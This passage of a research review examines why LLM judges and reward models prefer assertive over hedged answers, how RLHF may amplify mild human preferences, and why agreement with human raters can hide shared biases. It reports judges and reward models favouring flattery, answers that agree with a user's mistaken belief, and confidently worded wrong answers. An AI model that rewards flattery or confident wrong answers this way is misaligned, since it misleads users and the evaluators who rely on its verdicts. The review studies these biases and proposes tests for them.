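Each human participant saw one label 32 times and could form an impression of the supposed author, whereas the models judged each comment separately. A model that read all 32 comments in one conversation might be less stable.

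### The biases side by side

The table collects these comparisons and adds assertive phrasing. Rows dated 2023 or 2024 are history, since the judges in them are obsolete.

| Feature | People | LLM judges | Same items? | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length, both answers correct | Favour it: 67–68% | Favour it: 82–90% | Yes | Wu and Aji, 2023 |
| Greater length, ordinary answers | Favour it slightly | Favour it slightly less than people | Yes | Watts and colleagues, 2024 |
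| Order of the answers | Over 90% consistent | Over 90% consistent | Yes | Watts and colleagues, 2024 |
| False majority | Chose the backed answer: 47% | Vicuna 81%, GPT-4 0% | Similar | Koo and colleagues, 2023 |
| Irrelevant remark | Chose the answer it was about: 35% | Vicuna 78%, GPT-4 0% | Similar | Koo and colleagues, 2023 |
| Two hallucinated answers | Pick a winner: 53% | Pick a winner: 87% | Yes | Watts and colleagues, 2024 |
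| Flattery | No clear preference: about 50% | Favour it: about 75–85% | Yes | Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025 |
| List formatting | Favour it strongly | Reward models favour it equally | Yes | Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025 |
| Markdown | Two people: 57% | 53–97% | Yes, 30 pairs | Soumik, 2026 |
| "Written by human" on a fallacy | Rate it 0.95 points higher | Little change | Yes | Nahar and colleagues, 2026 |
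| Assertive phrasing | Plain, then strengthened, then hedged; plain beats hedged by 54.5% to 45.5% at most | Same order; plain beats hedged about 65% of the time for GPT-4o and 99.7% for GPT-4o-mini | No | Zhou and colleagues, 2024; EMBER, 2024; Datta and Baitalik, 2026 |

The preference for assertive phrasing looks most like the preference for length, since people and LLM judges share it and it is stronger in the LLMs. But this is the only row in which people and LLMs judged entirely different items. The human figure comes from ordinary pairs of answers that differed in quality, GPT-4o's from right answers paired with wrong ones, and GPT-4o-mini's from equally correct answers. Some of the increase from one figure to the next must come from these differences in the items.

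The matching order is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated judges ranking three kinds of wording would agree by chance one time in six. If both ranked hedges last for an ordinary reason, such as finding unsure-sounding replies less useful, they would agree on the order of the other two by chance half the time. The strengtheners in EMBER were often clumsy additions, which gives any reader another reason to rank them second.

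*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026), a newer study, found that people and models differ on a related preference. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged 27,734 pairs of answers on which people had already voted. All three models preferred answers that focused on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes over answers that favoured flexibility or embraced uncertainty, while people leaned the other way.

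That feature is broader than hedging, since an answer can recommend living with uncertainty in completely assertive prose. Wedgwood and colleagues also removed questions that have an objectively correct answer. So their result doesn't contradict the order in the table, but it is a reason not to assume that people and current models have the same attitude to uncertainty in general.

### The same choice for different reasons

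Wu and Aji's study shows that two judges can make the same mistake for different reasons. Crowdworkers and GPT-4 both tended to choose a long answer with several minor errors over a short correct one. Wu and Aji then asked them to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, GPT-4's ratings implied that it would choose the long answer 28% of the time, down from 65%. The crowdworkers' figure hardly changed, from 59% to 60%.

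GPT-4 could evidently recognise many of the errors but let length outweigh them. In some of its written explanations, it mentioned factual errors and still favoured the longer answer. The crowdworkers seem not to have checked the facts, so asking them about accuracy gave them no new information. In Cao and colleagues' terms, GPT-4's problem was prioritization and the crowdworkers' was perception.

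The same could be true of hedges. A person may prefer the plain reply because doubt usually signals a lack of knowledge, while GPT-4o-mini may just pick the reply that most closely matches the reference answer. If so, extra words that express no doubt, as in "As for the capital, it is Nouakchott", would make the model less likely to pick a reply but would hardly affect the person's choice.

Showing a reference answer should also help test whether people and LLM judges prefer assertive phrasing for different reasons. The reference removes a person's reason to distrust a hedged reply, but it gives a judge that relies on matching a text to compare the reply with. If seeing the reference weakened people's preference and strengthened the model's, the two preferences would have different causes even though both favor assertive replies. EMBER's human test can't show this because its raters marked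 single answers.

### One judge against an average of many people

A single LLM judge that makes thousands of choices is more like one person than a crowd. Comparing its percentage with a human average can therefore mislead, because people with strong but opposite preferences produce a mild average.

Suppose 60 people out of 100 choose the plain answer 95% of the time, and the other 40 choose the hedged answer 95% of the time. The plain answer wins 59% of the votes. In the choice model, that average gives a *b* of about 0.4, although each person's own *b* is about 2.9 or −2.9. A hundred people who each chose the plain answer 59% of the time would produce the same total.

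The rate at which raters agree with each other doesn't distinguish these crowds, because two people drawn at random agree on a pair about 52% of the time in both. The crowds differ in how consistent each person is over many pairs. Someone in the first crowd who judges 20 pairs will typically choose the same kind of answer 19 times, while someone in the second will typically choose one kind about 12 times and the other about 8. Soumik's two readers chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time, so the average wasn't hiding a strong preference in either reader.

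Human averages hide strong differences between people in other tasks. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people and an LLM judge compared 60 pairs of stories, one by a reasoning model and one by an ordinary model. The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 pairs (98.3%). People preferred it 55.2% of the time, but that average combines readers who favoured the reasoning models with others who didn't, so it doesn't show that a typical reader was nearly indifferent.

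The judge's nearly unanimous preference is also hard to attribute to one surface feature. It tended to score stories with shorter sentences higher, but it also preferred the reasoning model in 19 of the 20 DeepSeek pairs, where the two stories' sentences barely differed in length.

People's average preference can even reverse with the kind of text. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), research assistants compared human and GPT-4 texts without knowing which was which. They preferred the human-written product descriptions by 138 to 59, but GPT-4's scientific paper abstracts by 167 to 88. Wedgwood and colleagues found that people on a Reddit forum about academic life tended to favour shorter, more informal comments, although people in most of the other studies favoured longer answers.

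There is some reason to expect people to have opposite preferences about hedges, because Palmeira and Heath found that more reflective people tended to distrust high confidence, while others took it for expertise. So at least for forecasts, where certainty isn't possible, a human average near 50% could come from two groups with clear but opposite preferences. To test this, researchers would need to give each person enough plain and hedged pairs to measure that person's own preference, and count how many people are as consistent as GPT-4o-mini.

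## Did LLM judges learn the preference from people?

Developers train language models on human votes, so LLM judges may have picked up their preference for assertive phrasing from people. Reward models, which are trained on those votes and then used to train language models, penalize hedges, often severely. The evidence is weaker on where reward models get this preference, and weakest on whether LLM judges acquire it from them.

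### How 54% of votes could become 100% of verdicts

The process has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose one from each pair.
2. A reward model learns to give the chosen answers higher scores.
3. Training adjusts a language model so that it writes answers that score well.
4. Someone gives that language model a judging prompt and uses it as an LLM judge.

Suppose people choose the plain answer in 54% of pairs where the two answers are otherwise equally good, which is close to the higher estimate from the votes in *Relying on the Unreliable*. Most reward models work like the choice model from the first section, where the gap between two answers' scores determines how often people should choose each one. A 54% share corresponds to a gap of ln(0.54/0.46) = 0.16.

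Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate the effect of the third step. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds that the model writes the higher-scoring kind of answer by exp(β × score gap), where β measures how strongly training favours high scores. With a gap of 0.16, a model that wrote plain answers half the time before training would write them 83% of the time at β = 10 and 99% at β = 30. This could be why Llama 2 sounded so assertive in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. The effect is small if the model hardly ever hedged before training.

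Suppose the trained model, acting as a judge, scores answers as the reward model does and picks the higher-scoring one. "It is Nouakchott" always scores 0.16 more than "I think it is Nouakchott", so the judge always picks it. The human raters had the same mild preference for the plain answer, but their impressions varied enough that the hedged answer won 46% of the votes.

### What the calculation assumes

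The result depends on the judge having almost no random variation of its own. If the difference between its two scores also varies at random, the plain answer wins less often:

| Standard deviation of the random part | Plain answer wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% |
| 0.16 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 56% |

To match GPT-4o-mini's 1,276 wins in 1,280, the random part would need a standard deviation of about 0.06. That seems possible for two replies that differ by two words, but not for two long answers that differ in many ways.

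The calculation also assumes the preference is equally strong in every pair. Shapira and colleagues show that a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones, because the reward model fits the average of the log-odds. Suppose the plain answer won 54% of the votes in nine tenths of the pairs, but only 5% in the rest, perhaps because it was confidently wrong. The average log-odds for the plain answer would be −0.15, so the reward model would score hedged answers higher on average.

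The biggest assumption, in the fourth step of the arithmetic, is that a model taught to write plain answers by training on reward scores also prefers them when it judges someone else's. That is plausible, since a judge may favour text that resembles what it would have written, but it needn't be true.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the calculation doesn't explain how much weight GPT-4o-mini gives to wording. In Chatbot Arena, the answer that Gemini labelled more factually correct won 67.5% of the votes. That corresponds to a gap of 0.73, more than four times the 0.16 for wording. A judge that magnified all human preferences equally would keep that ratio, but for GPT-4o-mini, correctness counted only about twice as much as wording. This rough comparison suggests that people's preference between equally good answers is stronger than 54%, or that something else has added to the judge's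 preference.

A constant gap of 0.16 also can't explain why GPT-4o-mini called a tie in 89% of the pairs with two wrong answers, since the plain answer should then have won those pairs too.

### Do other human preferences grow this way?

The numbers for jargon are close to those in the calculation. Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled pairs from the data used to train four reward models, and found that raters had favoured the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. On controlled pairs, the reward models favoured jargon far more than people did, and contradicted the human majority more than half the time.

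Amplification seems to explain that result, but it can't explain the results across all five features in the controlled pairs. Having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices, and amplifying a preference can't reverse its sign. The reward models may have learned from the original pairs that jargon tends to appear in good answers, and then rewarded it where it added nothing. Similarly, if hedged answers in the training data are wrong more often, a reward model could learn to penalize hedging itself, even if the raters only disliked the errors.

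Other features of style give mixed support. Markdown fits amplification, since four of Soumik's five LLM judges shared the two readers' mild preference for it and showed it much more strongly. Flattery doesn't fit, because LLM judges favoured it strongly while people had no clear preference to magnify. The reward models' preference for flattery was similar to people's, so the LLM judges' stronger preference probably came from somewhere else. (The companies behind those judges train on their own data, which may contain more votes for flattery.)

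Shapira and colleagues tested the middle of the process for a related trait, agreement with a user's mistaken belief. Public reward models scored agreeing answers higher on average than answers that corrected the user on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of answers, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured it and fell on the others. This supports the third step, but the experiment started from finished reward models and didn't measure the original raters' preferences.

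### Reward models prefer a higher stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*) tested whether reward models favour confidence when the answer stays the same. After a prompt that explained the confidence scale, they added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to one copy of an answer and "Confidence: 2" to another, using random whole numbers from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher number above the other, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the answer. When they gave the better answer a low number and the worse one a high number, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than before.

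The researchers found the same preference in Tulu 2 DPO, a language model trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. This model is one step closer to an LLM judge, but the researchers calculated scores from its probabilities and didn't ask it for a verdict.

It's hard to say that the models copied this preference from raters, because preference datasets generally contain no such confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues note. The models might have generalized from raters' votes on wording. They might also treat a 9 as a good mark, since high numbers usually accompany praise in ratings and reviews.

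Leng and colleagues also retrained a reward model on pairs built to favor a high confidence score after a chosen answer and a low one after a rejected answer. The retrained model preferred low confidence on rejected answers, as intended. So preference data can remove this bias, although that doesn't prove that preference data created it.

### A hedge in front of the right answer

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to the two replies about Mauritania. They gave five reward models answers in the form "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". The questions came from four sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

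When the right answer was hedged, reward models scored it above an unhedged wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. Asking for a winner can't have caused this, because a reward model scores each answer separately.

Fein and colleagues then reduced the bias without retraining the models. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers before computing a score. The researchers averaged these lists separately for many hedged answers and for their plain versions, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that roughly corresponds to hedging. For each new answer, they removed the part of the list that lay along this direction, and the model computed its score from the rest.

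The table shows each model before and after the correction. The last two columns compare plain and hedged versions of the same right answer, as simple averages over the four sets. One column covers questions where the model had scored the plain right answer above the wrong ones, and the other covers the rest.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | Plain version preferred, model had ranked answers correctly | Plain version preferred, model had ranked them wrongly |
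|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 98% → 65% | 94% → 39% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 97% → 68% | 92% → 48% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 99% → 63% | 91% → 39% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 95% → 72% | 74% → 33% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 → −3.6 | 70% → 59% | 54% → 40% |

Before the correction, the four newer models preferred the plain version of a right answer about 97% of the time when they had ranked the answers correctly. That is nearly as one-sided as GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, and the reward models had no reference answer. But people and AI systems curated the Skywork preference data together, so three of these models may partly reflect the preferences of other AI models.

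After the correction, every model favoured plain wording when it had ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording when it had not. The 20 results for single question sets included two exceptions, both in mathematics. So the correction tracked the models' uncertainty fairly well if a wrong ranking is a sign of uncertainty, but a reward model can also be wrong without being close to undecided.

The correction seems to have uncovered this sensitivity rather than created it. The newer models already preferred plain wording less often when they had ranked the answers wrongly (88%) than when they had ranked them correctly (97%). The odds of preferring plain wording differed between the two cases by a factor of about 4.5 before the correction and 3.1 after it. The correction mainly removed a penalty that applied to every hedge.

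Fein and colleagues also found that the correction left average accuracy on a general test of reward models unchanged at 70.1%. A similar correction for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence was riskier. At full strength, it raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. In the second model, the direction evidently carried useful information about correctness as well as bias.

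### Four other explanations

An LLM judge could prefer plain answers without having learned to from human votes. Each explanation predicts something that would distinguish it from the others:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The judge learned from human votes | The preference appears or grows during preference training, and removing the tilt from the votes weakens it |
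| Plain answers look more like the reference answer | With a hedged reference, the judge prefers the hedged reply |
| Hedges are uncommon in factual writing | A model with no preference training already prefers plain answers |
| The prompt demands a winner | The preference disappears when the judge scores answers separately on a fine scale |
| The judge infers that a hedging writer knows less | The preference disappears when the judge knows that both answers are right, and strengtheners help an answer |

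Resemblance to the reference may well have contributed to GPT-4o-mini's result, but it can't fully explain the preference among LLM judges in general. The pairwise test by Lee and colleagues had no reference, and all five judges still tended to prefer answers without hedges. Datta and Baitalik could test the effect of resemblance by changing "Nouakchott" to "I think it is Nouakchott" in the reference and running the same pairs again.

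Having to pick a winner can explain why a preference looks so strong, but not why it nearly always favours the plain answer, since a judge with no preference would split its choices evenly. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, seven models scored interview answers separately, and all of them gave hedged answers lower scores, by 0.41 points (a small DeepSeek model) to 1.30 points (Llama 3.3 70B). Some of that gap may reflect differences in content. For instance, only the confident explanation of a programming term mentions that it helps engineers evaluate performance. The reward models in Fein and colleagues' test also scored answers separately, but the answers in each pair had the same content.

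If judges were inferring something about the writer, as people often do, "I am certain that it is Nouakchott" should do at least as well as "It is Nouakchott", but most of Lee and colleagues' judges gave it a lower score. Such an inference should also matter most when the judge can't identify the correct answer, but the reward models preferred plain wording more often when they had ranked the answers correctly. Telling Llama-3-70B that such phrases might be deceptive reduced the penalty for hedges only slightly. A stricter test would tell the judge that a program had added the hedges at random. The judge would then have no grounds for inferring anything about the writer from them, even if it still preferred the plain answers.

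In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people preferred plain texts to strengthened ones, as the judges did. This supports the explanation that the judges learned the preference from people's votes rather than arriving at it by inference. But it doesn't rule out that the judges prefer plain statements because they are the normal way to write down a fact, since strengtheners are also unusual in factual writing.

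### The same votes on different models

Reward models that learn from the same votes can still have different preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. The paper compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, one based on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama model preferred "Freedom".

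Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, models based on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, while those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the probabilities that the pretrained models assigned to these words before any preference training. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings.

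This shows that a reward model can have preferences that its raters didn't teach it. But Christian and colleagues studied words about values, and raters' votes may change what a model learned in pretraining less for those words than for hedges, because few pairs in a preference dataset are about love or freedom, while many contain "may" or "I think".

Fein and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of how the starting language model and the later training affect the penalty for hedges. Two of the Skywork models were trained the same way but start from Llama 8B and Qwen 8B, and their penalties differ by 4 points. The Skywork and AllenAI models based on Llama 8B start from the same family but were trained differently, and their penalties differ by 4.5 points. Neither change came close to removing a penalty of more than 20 points. Either both sets of preference data are biased against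 hedges, or both language models already were.

Hongli Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model based on the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions or chat. Moving the assertive wording from the better answer to the worse one still reversed 20.6% of the reward model's correct verdicts. The bias can therefore arise without earlier chat training, but it could come from pretraining, the preference data, or both.

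### Before and after preference training

The most direct test would compare the same language model before and after preference training. Leng and colleagues did this for models answering questions, though not for models judging answers. They had two models answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The models gave mostly high scores after preference training, but had used a wider range before it.

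Preference training may raise a model's stated confidence only slightly. Leng and colleagues report the accuracy and calibration error of a Llama 3 8B model that they trained themselves. If the model is overconfident at every level, the two add up to its average stated confidence. When the model answered without reasoning first, that sum was already between 87% and 99% on six sets of questions before preference training. Training with an ordinary reward model raised it by 0.2 to 1.8 points. On four of the six sets, the calibration error fell because accuracy improved by more than confidence did.

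Most of this model's overconfidence was therefore present before it learned from a reward model. The overconfidence could still have come from people, through example answers rather than votes. The model had already learned to imitate those answers, and whoever wrote or selected them may have liked them to sound sure.

Fein and colleagues say they did not examine how far language models learn these biases during RLHF. To test this for judges, researchers could show the two replies about Mauritania to one model after pretraining, again after it has learned from example answers, and again after preference training. A pretrained model may not follow a judging prompt reliably, so they could compare the probabilities it gives to "first" and "second", with the replies in both orders. If the preference came from votes, most of it should appear during preference training.

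## Can human ratings reveal this bias in an LLM judge?

Comparing LLM judges with people is a poor way to detect a preference for assertive phrasing if the judges learned that preference from people. Yet this is the usual test. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), for example, six annotators labelled responses that an LLM judge had also checked for rule violations. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. This suggests that the judge could replace one of the annotators, but it isn't evidence that the annotators were right.

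### Why a shared bias raises agreement

Suppose a test set includes 400 pairs in which the answers are equally good but one is more assertive, and a judge picks the assertive answer every time. If people pick it in 55% of those pairs, the judge agrees with them 55% of the time. If people pick it in 80%, agreement rises to 80%, so the same judge looks better when people share more of its bias.

| People who pick the assertive answer | Agreement with a judge that always picks it | Agreement with a judge that picks at random | Agreement between two people |
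|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 50% | 50.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 68% |

Now suppose that on the other 600 pairs, each judge agrees with people 85% of the time, and two people agree with each other equally often. Across all 1,000 pairs (bottom row), the biased judge agrees with people 83% of the time, the random judge agrees with them 71% of the time, and two people agree with each other 78% of the time. Someone who chose a judge by its agreement with people would pick the biased one and might conclude that it was more reliable than a person.

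Taking the majority of three votes makes this worse because it turns an 80% preference into a 90% one. If people had to choose a winner, a judge that correctly called all 400 pairs ties would agree with them on none.

### What other statistics add

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges in *Reliability without Validity* and warn that raw agreement makes the judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48.

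Chance agreement can't explain that whole gap, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties, while the kappa probably includes them. Much of the gap may therefore come from the judges' difficulty with ties.

Kappa also rises when people share the judge's bias. If the assertive answer comes first half the time, 55% agreement on the equal pairs gives a kappa of 0.10 and 80% gives 0.60. Researchers could avoid this by recording each verdict as "assertive" or "hedged" instead of "first" or "second". A judge that always picks the assertive answer would then have a kappa of 0 on those pairs, whatever people preferred.

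Asking the judge again doesn't help, since the same bias can recur every time. Two judges in Norman and colleagues' study had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but favoured one position by more than 10 percentage points. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also notes that averaging repeated verdicts can leave a systematic bias in place.

Overall agreement can also be high when agreement on one kind of item is weak. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), the correlation between LLM judges and people was 0.92 overall but only 0.23 to 0.41 on matching pairs. Some of that drop may occur simply because correlations shrink when all the items deserve similar scores. Still, a study of wording should report close pairs separately.

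### Disagreement over ties

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) reports where its LLM judge and human annotators disagreed. The judge, GPT-5-mini, compared answers from models with and without safety training, in several languages. Three native speakers, one each for English, Korean and Chinese, judged about 100 pairs in their own language. Kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66.

The judge and the annotators disagreed on 67 of 292 pairs, but picked opposite winners in only 20. In the other 47, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. When neither called a tie, they agreed 88% to 93% of the time. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the judge is a reliable proxy for people, and that the remaining disagreement is about ties rather than which answer is better.

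A bias about wording, though, should appear in the ties. The totals imply that at least one side called a tie in 94 pairs, and that both did in only 47 of them. A judge with a slight preference for assertive answers would turn some ties into wins, and this analysis would count those verdicts as mild disagreements. Yoon and colleagues say that both sides agreed on the winning direction in the other 47 pairs, but an annotator who calls a tie hasn't recorded a direction.

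It would help to know which answer GPT-5-mini chose when the annotator saw a tie. If it usually chose the less hedged one, it would seem to have a preference that the annotator lacked. The 178 pairs in which GPT-5-mini and the annotator chose the same winner can't reveal a preference that both share.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a stricter procedure, which needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one annotator and checks, for each item, whether the LLM or that annotator agrees better with the rest. The LLM beats the annotator if the share of items it wins is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the LLM's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 10 percentage points for crowdworkers and 20 for experts. The researcher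 repeats this for each annotator, and the LLM passes if it beats at least half of them.

The test shows clearly whether a judge can replace an annotator, but sharing the annotators' bias raises a judge's score. Suppose three crowdworkers each choose the assertive answer in 80% of equally good pairs, independently of each other. A judge that always chooses the assertive answer does at least as well as the left-out person on 99% of pairs, while that person does at least as well as the judge on 87%, so the judge passes easily. A judge that picks at random does at least as well as the person on only 74% of pairs, while the person does at least as well as the judge on 92%, so the judge fails because the gap is larger than the test allows.

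Calderon and colleagues prove that for verdicts of this kind, the ideal judge under their test always gives the annotators' majority verdict. In their simulations, annotators make independent random errors, so the results don't show what happens when annotators share a bias.

Calderon and colleagues found that sharing a habit with human raters can help an LLM judge pass the test. Human raters had given 89% of news summaries the top score for consistency. A small model, Mistral-7B, passed on that quality because it also gave top scores far more often than the other LLMs did. Across all the qualities, its scores correlated only 0.12 with people's. The summaries may well have deserved their high scores, but a judge can pass by giving high scores without telling good summaries from bad ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest reweighting the items when one score dominates.

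They also recommend using expert annotators where possible, and offer a version that compares the LLM and non-experts with a single trusted expert. That helps if the expert has checked the facts and doesn't share the bias.

### Checks that don't depend on people being right

| Check | With people | With an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | Mix them with ordinary pairs, so that the purpose isn't obvious | Show each pair in both orders |
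| Verified correctness | Score choices against the facts, not other people's votes | Compare accuracy when the right answer is plain and when it is hedged |
| Tie option | After a tie, ask which answer the person would pick if forced | Offer "both wrong" as a separate verdict |
| Experts with references | Give experts the correct answer and time to check it | Run the judge with and without the reference |
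| Regression with a style term | Estimate the style effect from votes | Estimate it from verdicts on the same pairs |
| Whole distribution | Report how many people chose each verdict | Record the probability of each verdict |

Minimal pairs work because the right verdict on correctness is known in advance to be a tie, however many people prefer one wording. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested citations this way by adding source labels and similar material to one of two answers with the same content. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time. Even a recent, capable judge can therefore strongly prefer one style of presentation.

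Judges that agree with people about equally often can still differ widely in how well they identify correct answers. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human preferences on MT-Bench 84.1% and 84.8% of the time. On JudgeBench, which has labels for objective correctness, they scored 66.4% and 95.6%. JudgeBench has different questions, so the gap may reflect ability more than taste.

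Regression is most useful when researchers can't control the wording. If people and the judge share a bias, their style effects will be similar, so each estimate matters as well as the difference between them. A simpler option is to compare only pairs of answers that match on the style feature. When Yoon and colleagues kept only answers of similar length, the extra loss from safety training outside English fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for one model and from 10.9 to 8.0 for another. Matching on hedges could similarly show how much of a difference between models depends on hedging.

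### Do prompts reduce the bias?

Several teams have tried to make judges less sensitive to style. The table compares their results with the original judge's. The interview figures are the gap between average scores for confident and hedged answers, and the markdown figures are the share of verdicts favoring markdown minus the share favoring prose.

| Change to the judge | Measure | Before | After |
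|---|---|---|---|
| Critique its own verdict for bias, gpt-oss-120b (Yin and colleagues) | Right answer chosen over an emphatic wrong one | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Use a separate critic model, gpt-oss-120b (Yin and colleagues) | Same | 92.4% | 91.4% |
| Anti-bias prompt (*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*) | Gap in interview scores | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Anti-bias prompt with reasoning (same study) | Same | 0.67 | 0.52 |
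| Fine-tuning (same study) | Same | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Reason before the verdict, Claude Sonnet 4 (Soumik) | Preference for markdown | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Combined method, Claude Sonnet 4 (Soumik) | Same | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Self-critique halved the errors of gpt-oss-120b and worked about as well as a warning in advance. The separate critic didn't help, possibly because it had learned to detect four other biases. But these tests had no pairs in which both answers were right. In the interview study, which is closer to that case, the prompt alone removed only about a tenth of the gap.

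Soumik's last result shows that choosing a method by its agreement with people can leave a bias in place. The combined method has the judge reason and score five criteria, then repeats the comparison with the answers swapped. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% but didn't reduce its preference for markdown. Reasoning alone did reduce that preference, though it raised agreement only to 65.2%.

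Giving a judge sample verdicts carries a similar risk. Calderon and colleagues found that most judges agreed with people more when given four examples labelled with the annotators' majority verdict. If those annotators disliked hedges, the examples could lead the judge to penalize hedges too.

A prompt can also overcorrect for bias. The strictest instruction from Zhao and colleagues stopped judges from choosing a slightly worse answer because it had citations, which GPT-5.5 had done in up to 50.5% of cases. But strict instructions also made judges call ties when one answer was better. Two annotators had independently checked these pairs, and both preferred the same answer in 91 of 100. Human ratings were useful here because they showed which ties were mistakes.

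Zhao and colleagues largely avoided the problem by splitting the task into two steps. The first rewrites both answers without the citation formatting but keeps the content and reasoning, and the second compares the rewritten versions. Judges then picked the better answer 96.5% to 100% of the time. The same method could remove "I think" before a judge compares answers for correctness. It would be a poor choice for judging usefulness, because a reader may need to know that the writer was unsure.

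### The probabilities behind a verdict

An LLM judge gives every possible verdict a probability, but researchers usually record only the most likely one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tests the average instead, weighting each score by its probability. In the paper's illustration, two stories both have a most likely score of 5, but their averages are 3.84 and 3.31.

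The average score identified the preferred answer more often than the most likely score did in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges scored answers separately without reasoning first, using the average raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores were equal in 17% of pairs, and in 72% of those pairs the average was higher for the preferred answer.

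When two answers are equal, breaking the tie can turn a negligible preference into a win every time. The size of the difference is a more useful measure of bias than the winner. GPT-4o-mini's 1,276 wins could come from a judge that gave the plain answer a probability of 55% or 99% in each pair.

Researchers should record these probabilities before the judge starts to reason. When GPT-4o compared two answers directly, reasoning first cut the average standard deviation of its verdicts from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning often made the scores less accurate too. Probabilities recorded before reasoning would show whether the model's preference was slight or strong, which a count of wins can't. But a 55% probability from one model still isn't the same as 55% of people choosing an answer.

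### The missing human experiment

In EMBER's human test, people didn't compare pairs of answers, so the test couldn't measure a preference between two correct ones. A better experiment would use a few hundred factual questions, with each verified answer written in plain, strengthened and hedged forms. People would compare each form with the other two, in random order. Mild hedges such as "I think" and strong ones such as "I'm not sure" should be separate categories, because people react to them very differently.

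Some pairs should include a wordy answer with no hedge, such as "As for the capital, it is Nouakchott", to separate a dislike of hedges from a dislike of extra words. Others should include a wrong answer, to check that people are paying attention and to measure how often wording leads them to choose it.

Three changes to the task would help explain any preference:

| Change | What a difference would suggest |
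|---|---|
| Allow ties or force a choice | Some people only used the hedge to break a tie |
| Ask which answer is "more correct" or "more useful" | People see assertive wording as useful, not as a sign of correctness |
| Show or withhold the reference answer | People used confidence as evidence of correctness |

Each person would see one of eight versions of the task, which differ in whether people have the reference, whether they can call a tie, and whether they are asked which answer is more correct. The clearest evidence of bias in the LLM judge would be a human preference for plain answers in the version with all three.

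Random order also limits the damage from careless raters. In Soumik's formatting test, a third volunteer chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Soumik excluded these answers, but because the order was random, they were split between markdown (14) and prose (16), so including them would have added noise but no false preference.

LLM judges should get the same items and instructions as the human raters, and see every pair in both orders. Including GPT-4o-mini would allow comparison with PolyJudge-Uncertain, and including newer judges would show whether the preference for assertive phrasing has weakened. Repeating a question to the same judge adds little, so the budget is better spent on more questions.

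### How many comparisons would it take?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference against 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 780 independent comparisons:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times \sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

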